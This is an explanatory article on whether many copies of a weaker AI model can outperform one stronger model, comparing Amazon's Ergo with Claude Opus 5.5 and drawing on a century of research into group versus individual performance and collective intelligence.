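# Whether many copies of a weaker AI model outperform one stronger model

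## What exactly is being compared?

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets in a long and costly training run. The developer can then run as many copies of the model at once as its computers can handle. Weaker and stronger models sell at very different prices, so a fixed budget buys either many runs of a cheap, weaker model or a few runs of an expensive, stronger one. Which option gets more done depends on the work, the budget and how the user combines the results.

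The price gap between a weaker and a stronger model can be wide. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office work whose weights anyone can download. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of them on the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. An attempt by Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 on average. Amazon's cloud division says Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 and was about 3.5 times as fast, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost around $14 and took about 50 minutes.

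Ten attempts with Ergo cost the same as one with Opus 5.5. If Ergo's failures are random, so that it may pass a task it failed before, ten attempts will solve nearly every task at least once and Ergo will win easily. If it fails on the same 35 tasks in every hundred each time, the nine extra attempts add nothing and Opus 5.5 keeps its twenty-point lead. A buyer can't tell from the pass rates alone which case is closer to the truth. Even in the first case, someone still has to find a successful attempt among the ten.

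Amazon, which sells Ergo, reports that it scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public programming test (74.2 to 71.3), but far lower on an in-house test called Ultra Long Horizon (20.5 to 60.1). Which model is weaker therefore depends on the task. The price gap also varies. The software developer Adam Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. His *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* reports that Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and Ergo between $0.21 and $0.35, so Opus 5.5 was three to five times as expensive. He ran each model only once, so the result proves little, but a buyer with the same job would be choosing between three to five attempts with Ergo and one with Opus 5.5 for about the same price.

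The list prices help explain the difference. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Ergo costs $1 and $3. Opus 5.5 is therefore four times as expensive for input and about 6.7 times as expensive for output. A tenfold gap in cost per task suggests that Opus 5.5 also processed more text than Ergo on Amazon's test, whereas on Bien's job Ergo wrote 23% more than Opus 5.5.

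### The terms

A *copy* is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots, but a user can give each copy its own instructions and documents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes that the computers used to train a very powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, working separately on unrelated tasks or all together.

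An *agent* is a copy that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A copy that answers a single question and stops is not an agent. A *swarm* is many agents working in parallel on one goal. Some swarms have a *lead agent* that divides the work, hands out the parts and assembles the results.

*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. For one attempt, it grows roughly with the amount of text the model reads and writes, multiplied by the number of weights it uses for each token. A model can use far fewer weights for each token than it has in total. The journalist Paul Gillin reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026) that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion at a time. Its design splits the network into smaller parts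 and switches on a few of them as needed.

The remaining terms apply when there are several attempts at the same problem. *Coverage* is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *Selection* means picking the right answer from the attempts. A *verifier* is whatever checks an attempt, which could be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, or another model acting as judge. Extra attempts can raise coverage but never lower it, so coverage can overstate how useful the attempts are. Suppose ten copies of Ergo each try the same hundred tasks, and at least one copy succeeds on 95 of them. Coverage is 95%, but a user who has no verifier and picks one attempt at random for each task gets about 65 working solutions, the same as from a single copy.

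### What the two sides hold in common

Groups have an advantage partly because they have more resources. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of groups to their having more sensory information, memory, processing capacity and ways to act than an individual, although coordinating is difficult. If ten copies of a weaker model beat a stronger model while using ten times as much computation, that is therefore weak evidence about whether numbers matter more than ability. A *matched budget* addresses this problem by giving both sides the same amount of a chosen resource, though the choice of resource can determine which side wins.

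Comparing the models at equal computation shows which makes better use of a given set of chips. Comparing them at equal price shows which a customer should buy. These results can differ because a price also includes the seller's profit and any current discount. Comparing them at equal elapsed time is useful to anyone with a deadline. Removing the limit on copies shows what the weaker model could achieve with unlimited resources, which matters if the worry is what someone with a very large data centre could do with it.

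In an invented example, two models attempt a puzzle whose answers can be checked automatically. The weaker model has a 1 in 20 chance of solving it on each attempt, and each attempt costs $1, takes 10 minutes and uses one unit of computation. The stronger model has a 1 in 4 chance, and each attempt costs $10, takes 30 minutes and uses four units. Attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't make later failures more likely.

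| Both sides get | Weaker model | Stronger model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 attempts, 2 right on average | 4 attempts, 1 right on average | Weaker |
| 40 units of computation | 40 attempts, 2 right on average | 10 attempts, 2.5 right on average | Stronger |
| One hour, one copy at a time | 6 attempts, 0.3 right on average | 2 attempts, 0.5 right on average | Stronger |
| As many copies as they like | Almost certainly right after 10 minutes | Almost certainly right after 30 minutes | Weaker, by 20 minutes |

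Small changes to the example can change which model wins. With a deadline of 20 minutes, the stronger model never finishes, so the weaker one wins the third row. If the stronger model's price falls to $4, it wins the first row. If the weaker model can't solve the puzzle at all, it loses wherever the stronger model has time to finish, no matter how many copies are run. And without a checker, the 2 right answers that $40 bought from the weaker model are mixed in with 38 wrong ones, which for most purposes is worse than the stronger model's 1 right answer out of 4.

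The same considerations apply to Ergo and Opus 5.5. For $14, the buyer gets ten attempts from Ergo or one from Opus 5.5. A single copy of Ergo completes only three attempts in the 50 minutes that Opus 5.5 needs for one, but ten copies running in parallel would finish all ten in about 15 minutes. The prices aren't enough to compare the two models at equal computation, which would require knowing how many weights Opus 5.5 uses at a time.

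Checking the attempts also costs money. The Rundown AI advises businesses to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. If a programmer paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to read each attempt, reading ten costs $100, far more than the $14 spent on the model.

### Attempts, votes and teams

The ten copies described so far each attempt the whole task without seeing the others' work, and a verifier chooses among their answers. Independent attempts suit programming and formal mathematics, where a machine can check an answer far more easily than it can find one.

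Voting doesn't need a verifier. The copies all answer the same question, and the most common answer is chosen. The answers have to be easy to compare, like a number or a choice from a list, whereas two correct programs rarely match line for line. The right answer also has to be more common than any single wrong one, so a vote can fail on a problem that several of the copies solved. In the puzzle above, where the weaker model is right once in 20 attempts, a vote succeeds only if the wrong answers vary widely.

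In a team, a lead agent or an agreed procedure divides the job into parts, and the copies work on different parts at the same time. A team can take on a job too long for any single copy to finish, which neither a vote nor a set of independent attempts can do. But the parts have to fit together at the end, and the agents have to keep one another informed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate efficiently when each can treat another as a tool that takes a clear request and returns a clear result, but have trouble working together as long-lived peers with their own goals and no settled hierarchy.

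These methods are easy to combine. A lead agent can split a job into twenty parts and request five attempts at each. If an experiment reports only the total number of agents, readers can't tell which method produced the result.

Copies can also be used simply to get more work done. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists this under aggregation, noting that a large number of people can do mental work faster than one person. A big accounting firm, for example, handles more accounts than a lone accountant. Nobody disputes that a thousand copies of a competent, cheap model will finish a thousand unrelated tasks of ordinary difficulty. The dispute is about whether many copies help with a single task that one copy of the weaker model would probably get wrong.

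### More minds and better minds

The best-known version of this contrast comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three kinds of intellect far beyond the human level. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster. A digital emulation of a brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, for example, would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far cleverer, in roughly the way that people are cleverer than other animals.

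Many copies of a weaker model fit Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, and one stronger model fits his quality form. Bostrom wrote that collectives do well on problems that break easily into parts, where members can find solutions in parallel and check them independently. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, which suggests that for some tasks no number of weaker minds can substitute for a better one.

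Bostrom did not think the differences between the forms would be permanent. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, explains that the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do straight away, but share "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually build the others. Enough copies of a weaker model, working as AI researchers, might design the stronger model that replaces them.

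Grace doubted that having more workers is an advantage in itself. Ten people working at normal speed need a task that splits into parallel pieces, lose time talking to each other, and can't finish any one piece faster than a single person could. One person working at ten times the speed has none of these problems. The fast person would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people would find it only a little sooner than one would. Grace considered the objection that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but answered that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. The comparison has become practical for AI because customers can now buy speed too. Ergo normally writes more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's own chips, and Gillin reports that the same model reaches 2,200 on newer hardware.

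Readers of Grace's post argued about whether human science shows the limits of adding more researchers. One reader had counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader concluded that adding more scientists now achieves next to nothing, but the counts were not online to check. Others answered that early scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Another reader made what seems the fairest point, that all the competing explanations fit the known facts.

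In 2014 all this was speculation about machines that did not exist. Laboratories now run large swarms of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a swarm of 1,000 at Anthropic, and *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports one of 10,000 at OpenAI. Anthropic's agents ran an early version of one of the strongest models available, so the laboratories are combining numbers with ability. It is still disputed whether the numbers add much. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability. The answer matters for safety as well as for budgets. If numbers can substitute for ability, a person with a downloaded model like Ergo and enough chips has something close to a stronger model, and rules based only on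 the strength of a single copy will not cover it.

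## When do groups of people outperform their best member?

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and whether the group does better depends heavily on which individual it is compared with. The average member is the easiest to beat, the best member is harder, and an outside expert stronger than everyone in the group is harder still. Nearly all experiments compare the group with its average or best member. When ten copies of Ergo are compared with one run of Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 is an outside expert, because it isn't one of the ten.

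The best member of a small group is also usually good rather than exceptional. Among three people drawn at random, the most able is on average at the 75th percentile of the population they came from. Among five, the most able is on average at the 83rd. Three students who together outperform the best of them have outperformed a good student, which is much easier than outperforming a professional mathematician.

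### What the task allows

The American psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) that what a group can achieve in principle depends on its members' abilities and on how the task combines their contributions.

| Task type | How the work combines | Example | Weak group against one strong outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Efforts add up | Pulling a rope | Enough members will win |
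| Disjunctive | One member's answer becomes the group's | A logic puzzle | The group wins only if some member can solve it and the others accept the solution |
| Conjunctive | Everyone has to succeed | Climbers roped together | The outsider wins, and extra members can only slow the group |
| Compensatory | The group averages its members' judgements | Guessing a room's temperature | The group can win if some members guess too high and others too low |
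| Discretionary | Members decide how much each contribution counts | A committee ranking job applicants | The result depends on whether the group listens to the right people |

These types assume that everyone works on the same thing. Steiner called such tasks unitary, and he called tasks divisible if members take different parts. A divisible task can still be conjunctive. Twenty people can each write one part of a program at the same time, but if one broken part stops the whole program from running, the result depends on the worst programmer.

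### Lost coordination and lost effort

Groups usually fall short of what their members' abilities allow, a shortfall Steiner called process loss. In Max Ringelmann's classic rope-pulling experiment, one man pulling alone averaged 63 kg, three men together pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg, according to *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979). Without losses, eight men would have pulled 504 kg, about twice as much. Going from three men to eight added less than 18 kg per extra man. One man four times as strong as the average would have pulled 252 kg, more than all eight together.

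The men might have pulled at different moments or in slightly different directions, or each might have tried less hard. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues separated these causes in *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974). They first had 17 groups of six male students pull a rope attached to an electronic gauge, alone and in every group size up to six. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo strength, trios at 82% and groups of six at 78%. The loss almost levelled off after the third person, whereas in Ringelmann's experiment it had kept growing.

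They then blindfolded 36 other students and had each one pull alone while believing they had partners. The supposed partners were assistants who swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion but didn't pull. Students pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at 86% when they thought they had five. Poor coordination can't explain this drop, because nobody else was pulling. When the two experiments are compared, reduced effort accounts for nearly all of the loss in pairs and trios, and about two-thirds of it in groups of six.

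Latane and his co-authors named this reduced effort "social loafing" and looked for it in clapping and cheering. Pairs of students produced 71% of the sound pressure that their solo performances added up to, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. Separate noises partly cancel, so the sound pressure from several equally loud people grows only with the square root of their number. That would give 71%, 50% and 41% even if everyone clapped as hard as they could, so these figures are weaker evidence of loafing than they look. In a second experiment, students wore blindfolds and headphones so that the researchers could make them believe others were shouting with them. This let the researchers measure effort separately from the losses caused by combining sounds, and they found that effort also fell.

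### Problems where trios beat their best member

Groups are more likely to outperform their best member on problems that take several steps of reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's letters-to-numbers problems. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the solver has to work out which letter stands for which digit in as few rounds as possible. In each round, the solver proposes a sum such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters, for example F. The solver then guesses the digit for one letter, such as A = 1, and learns whether the guess is right.

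*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) gave two of these problems to individuals and to groups of two to five, with 760 students in total according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of individuals working separately, and they proposed more complex sums, which reveal more of the letter-to-number code. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

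Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, ran a smaller version with 90 students and a limit of ten rounds. They counted a failure as 11 rounds.

| Who worked on the problem | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Trios working together | 6.7 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Second-best of three individuals | 9.9 |
| Worst of three individuals | 10.6 |
| Pairs working together | 8.9 |
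| Best of two individuals | 8.9 |

Only ten trios took part, but they beat a demanding benchmark, because Wiley and Jensen picked the best individual after seeing the results, and that person may have been lucky as well as able. Trios also wasted fewer rounds. 20% of them repeated a sum whose answer they could already have known, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. Trios probably did well because each round is a small disjunctive task. Different members can have the best idea in different rounds, and the others can check it immediately.

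The budget here is the number of people and rounds. A trio used 6.7 rounds on average, while three people working separately used about four times as many in total. This difference matters if answers from the experimenter are hard to get. Wiley and Jensen did not report how long the discussions took, so the trios may have spent more working time per round.

Groups do less well when nobody can prove an idea right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four and sets of four individuals to infer a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already contradicted, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. Talking can also hinder groups when the task is to produce many ideas. In *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* (2004),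 four people brainstorming separately outperformed groups of four who met face to face.

### The dispute over team exams

The most lopsided result in favour of groups comes from university courses. In a 1989 study, Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black had students take a test alone and then immediately retake it as a team, with both scores counting towards their grades. Of 222 teams, 215 scored higher than their best member. The researchers saw this as an "assembly bonus", where a group achieves more than any member or any combination of the members' separate efforts.

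Beating the best member's total is easier than meeting that definition. Suppose three students each get seven out of ten, and no two of them miss the same question. At least two of them have the right answer to every question, so a majority vote scores ten out of ten, three points more than the best member, without anyone having a new idea.

R. Scott Tindale and James Larson made this objection using computer simulations and new data. They compared each team's score with the score it would have earned by adopting the right answer whenever any member had it. In a question-by-question analysis, the teams never reached that level. Michaelsen and his co-authors replied that the simulations were wrong and the new data too limited to trust, but Tindale and Larson stood by their position. *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) contains the whole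 exchange.

Tindale and Larson make the stronger argument about what counts as a bonus. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants a good exam score, since the teams did beat their best members. It matters much more when a team is compared with an outside expert. A team that only pools answers its members already have can beat an expert who knows less than all of them combined, but it can't answer a question that no member could answer alone.

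### Facts that only one member knows

Groups often fail to pool what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every student read all of it, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's good points, although the four together had the full evidence. Only 24% of those groups chose the best candidate in one version of the experiment, and 12% in another.

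Before any discussion, 67% of the students who had read everything preferred the best candidate, so one average person with the whole file did much better than four people who each had part of it. Psychologists call this way of dividing information a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

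Group discussions tend to focus on what everyone already knew, partly because a fact that more people know is more likely to come up. In a group of four, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to defend the choice they came in with, and the others can easily dismiss a fact that only one person remembers.

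### How much difficulty matters

These experiments use different tasks, so they can't show whether groups gain an advantage as a task gets harder. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay et al., 2021) therefore varied the difficulty of a single task. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

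The researchers first had 1,200 people solve five of these puzzles alone, to measure their skill. They then invited everyone back and assigned 591 people to trios that could talk by text chat, while 237 others worked alone. Everyone had up to ten minutes per puzzle. They compared the trios with sets of three people who had worked alone. From each set they chose one person as a manager might, either at random or by the best score, speed or efficiency in the first round.

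The trios found better solutions than a randomly chosen person at every level of difficulty, but slightly worse ones than the person with the best earlier score. On the hardest puzzles, they were as fast as the fastest individual and had the highest efficiency (score divided by time), but they were less efficient than the selected individuals on easy puzzles.

Almaatouq and colleagues used timestamps for every move to see how trios spent their time. Trios kept searching after finding their best solution and were slow to agree that they had finished, which wasted roughly as much time on easy puzzles as on hard ones. On hard puzzles they made up for the lost time by finding their best solution sooner. They also submitted something worse than their best solution 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

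The trios look less efficient when measured by total labour, because three people who take as long as the fastest individual have done three times as much work. If a manager has to pay all three anyway, the trio is a good choice for a hard puzzle, but a manager who is free to hire only the ablest gets nearly the same result for a third of the wages.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect of difficulty. In *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?*, groups did well on simple problems, but people working separately outperformed them on complex ones. *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) repeated the room puzzles over video calls with 85 people. On easy puzzles, groups averaged 100% of the maximum score and individuals averaged 94%. On harder puzzles, groups averaged 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This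 evidence is weak because each group condition had only seven trios, and the harder puzzles had only eight students and eight rules. Still, in all three experiments, groups' solutions to hard problems were no better than those of the best of the same number of individuals.

### Kasparov versus the World

Few studies test a group against someone stronger than all its members, but one chess game came close to such a test. In June 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated player, began an online game against the World, a team that anyone could join. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The World resigned after 62 moves and four months.

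Most of the voters would have lost quickly on their own, so the World did far better than its average member. Kasparov later said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. He still won, although his opponents had vastly more people and working hours.

The game is hard to interpret as a test of whether many weaker players can beat a stronger one. Microsoft, the host, had appointed four young players to recommend moves, and for much of the game the voters followed one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She organised and combined the analysis that other players posted online, much as a lead AI agent does with other agents' work. Strong players and chess programs contributed to that analysis, so it's unclear whether the World outplayed its own best member.

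The World had other problems. Its members discussed their plans on a public forum, which Kasparov admitted to reading. One participant claimed to have cast many false votes for a move late in the game. Soon afterwards, Krush's advice did not appear in time, and the voters chose a losing move. With better organisation the World might have drawn, but a draw would not have shown that many weaker players beat one stronger player when both sides have the same budget.

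### What could carry over to copies of a model

Steiner's task types should also apply to AI models, because they describe how work is combined, regardless of who does it. Some coordination losses are likely too, though the human percentages are no guide to their size. To fix one of the trios' failings, Almaatouq and colleagues suggested saving the best solution found so far, which a program can do automatically whenever it can score the attempts.

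Social loafing is the finding least likely to carry over to AI copies. The students pulled less hard when they thought others were pulling too, but a copy doesn't get tired, and its operator decides how much computation it gets. A copy might still leave work to others, because models learn from human writing, but that would have to be tested separately. The advantage of trios over larger groups may also be specific to people, who can't all talk at once.

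Hidden profiles fall in between. Copies have no reputation to protect, but when members of any group hold different documents, a fact that several of them hold is still more likely to be mentioned than a fact only one holds. Researchers have since run similar tests on AI agents. An operator can avoid the problem by giving every copy all the documents, if the model can read that much text at once.

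The exam result is the most likely to mislead a buyer of AI models. Michaelsen's teams gained so much because their members got different questions wrong. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so pooling their answers should help less. A team of different models would be more like Michaelsen's student teams.

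## Do groups have a general intelligence of their own?

Most of the experiments above tested groups on one kind of task. A trio that quickly cracks letter-to-number codes might still be poor at planning a project or negotiating a deal. Some psychologists think that groups, like people, have a general ability that helps them with almost everything, which they call the collective intelligence factor, or *c*. The best-known research on *c* suggests that it depends more on how members work together than on how clever they are. If the same is true of AI, good organisation could make up for much of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one.

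### What factor analysis measures

The idea of general intelligence comes from research on individuals. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists measure the link between two tests with a correlation, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. When every pair of tests has a positive correlation, a natural explanation is that one underlying ability helps with all of them. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This combination is the first factor, which Spearman called *g*, for general intelligence.

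Researchers usually report how much of the total variation (variance) the first factor explains. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. Five tests with correlations of 0.28 give 42%, which is typical of intelligence tests. But five unrelated tests still give 20%, and three give 33%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

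The percentage doesn't explain why scores correlate, either. Some groups might do well on everything because they are clever, and others because they try harder. The percentage also depends on who takes part. A sample that mixes ten-year-olds with adults will produce higher correlations than a sample of adults alone, because the adults will do better on nearly every test.

### The 2010 experiments

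*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked for up to five hours on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, typing and planning a shopping trip, then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem. Together, the two studies had 699 participants.

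The first factor explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor in each. A group's c score also predicted how well it played checkers (r = 0.52), although checkers was not used to calculate c.

Members' own intelligence seemed to matter much less. Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence test score and at 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that each score has in common with c, which is only about 2% and 4%.

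Social skills were better predictors. Members' average score on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, which Woolley and colleagues used to measure social sensitivity, had a correlation of 0.26 with c. Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, those where a few people dominated the conversation had lower c (a correlation of −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns). Groups with more women had higher c (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Motivation, satisfaction and group cohesion did not predict c. Woolley and colleagues suggested that raising a group's intelligence would be much easier than raising an individual's.

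The evidence that member ability hardly matters is weaker than the evidence for c. The first study had only 40 groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, since a correlation in a sample that small must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. On the design problem, intelligence correlated significantly with performance among 63 people working alone (0.33), while the correlation between groups' average intelligence and their performance was not significant (0.18). The difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance.

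Random assignment also makes groups more alike than individuals. The average ability of three people drawn at random varies only 58% as much as the ability of single people, which makes the effect of ability harder to detect. Using many copies doesn't narrow the ability gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 in this way, because every copy of the weaker model is weaker in the same way.

### Groups that showed no general factor

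Barlow and Dennis (2016) studied groups that communicated only by computer and found no collective intelligence factor. They warned managers that a virtual group that does well on one type of task won't necessarily do well on others.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of research on the factor, describes Barlow and Dennis's study. In it, 86 groups of three to five people suggested ways to increase tourism, chose two of four college applicants, and planned a shopping trip. The groups then ran an imaginary sweet manufacturer, and their results on this more complex task correlated at only 0.01 to 0.15 with their results on the other three.

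In Barlow and Dennis's study, the first factor explained 42% of the variance, nearly the same as in Woolley's experiments, even though the correlations among the first three tasks were all negative. With three unrelated tasks, it would have explained 33%. The 42% alone could therefore be mistaken for confirmation of c.

Typing instead of talking is probably not the reason for Barlow and Dennis's result. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), Woolley and her co-authors reported a general factor that explained 49% of the variance in 32 groups that talked face to face and 41% in 36 groups that used text chat. The choice of tasks is a more likely reason. Rowe and colleagues point out little evidence that Barlow and Dennis's tasks measure ability reliably, and picking two of four applicants leaves a lot to luck.

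### Clever groups or clever members?

Bates and Gupta accepted that groups have a general factor but disagreed about where it comes from. Their *Smart groups of smart people* (2017) describes three studies with 312 participants in total. Members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. When they combined two of the studies in a single statistical model, the share was "indistinguishable from 100%". On this view, c is a measure of the members' own intelligence.

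The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with Woolley's 2%. Bates and Gupta had only 106 groups, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Their tasks, such as filling in missing letters and solving visual puzzles, were closer to ordinary intelligence tests. On these tasks a clever member can often find the answer and show the others that it's right, whereas Woolley's shopping trip required more coordination. In Steiner's terms, the tasks may have combined members' work differently, although Rowe and colleagues cite an earlier review in which his categories made little difference to how much intelligence mattered.

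In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and argued that the correlations between tasks were too low and irregular to support a general factor. In Woolley's first study, for example, the proposed factor, c, accounted for 53% of the variance in the groups' visual puzzle scores but only 10% in brainstorming. A World Economic Forum article (2017) reports Credé's view that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect a team's performance, and that no single factor can predict it.

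Credé and Howardson also suspected a statistical artefact. The same people stay together for every task, so one very able or very lazy member can raise or lower all of a group's scores, which makes the tasks look related even if the group has no general ability of its own. When they separated out the variation due to individual members in simulations, most of the relationship between the tasks disappeared.

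Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the correlations and that the data did not support the idea that members' effort and ability had inflated them. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. Rowe and colleagues gave 85 people a standard intelligence test and found that the general factor, *g*, explained an average of 30% of the variance in each part, about the same as c does for group tasks. This favours Woolley, because a threshold strict enough to rule out c might also rule out *g*.

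### The pooled evidence

The largest analysis supports Woolley. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. How a group collaborated was the best predictor of c, followed by the members' individual skill and then by the group's composition, such as the proportion of women. Woolley co-wrote this paper, which gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

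Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that these were all the team's own studies, and that only about half had been published. The analysis covered only groups that took the team's online set of tests. It left out published work by others, most of which reached different conclusions.

Results have differed depending on who ran the study. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues covered 19 samples. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while all seven independent attempts failed, some only partially. Bates and Gupta, for instance, found a general factor but traced it to the individual members.

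The review also compared how well c and members' intelligence predicted performance on later tasks, and found average correlations of 0.26 for c and 0.06 for intelligence. However, nearly all the studies in the comparison came from Woolley's team, and three earlier reviews of group performance put the correlation for average intelligence at 0.28. Most of the studies were also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. It would therefore be premature to ignore ability when choosing a team.

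More recent work suggests that one factor may be too simple. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) pooled data on 745 teams. A later review with the same lead author found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity. Rowe and colleagues' 2024 experiment tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors, roughly knowledge and reasoning, fitted better than one, although the sample is too small to settle the matter. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the 1,356 groups and divided collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning. Its model is hierarchical, so it can still include a general factor above these three.

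Human groups that do well on one structured mental task probably tend to do well on others. Both teamwork and member ability probably contribute, but researchers still disagree about how much each matters.

### What this would mean for copies of a model

If Woolley's team is right, someone with a fixed budget should put more effort into organising cheap agents before paying for a better model. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group is about as good as its members, so the stronger model has the advantage. If Credé and Howardson are right, a group's success at programming is a poor guide to its success at research, so a buyer would have to test it on each kind of work.

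Even a large and independent c would not show that many weak copies can beat a strong model. A c score ranks a group only against other groups in the same study, and none of these studies included an outside expert.

Another difficulty in applying the results to AI is that copies of one model all have the same ability. Human teams do well partly by working out who is best at a task and letting that person do more of it. Copies can't improve this way, though an operator can easily give them equal turns to speak. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that prompting agents to think about what the others might do helped them settle into stable cooperation towards a shared goal. According to the paper, more work is needed to establish when such groups achieve more than their separate parts.

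### Tests on groups of language models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, looked for c directly. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight older models. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing those of the agents they were linked to. The group's final answer was usually the most common one. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, chess moves, programming and writing.

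The first factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 43% in Woolley's first study. Scores on any four tasks also predicted the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. Groups of AI models therefore have a general factor in the statistical sense.

A general factor among groups may simply reflect the ability of the models in them. Single models show a similar pattern, since a strong model tends to beat a weak one at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier research by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 65.6% of the variance among single models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten tests. Zhou's sample also mixed very weak models with much stronger ones, which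 raises the correlations between tests, just as mixing children with adults would.

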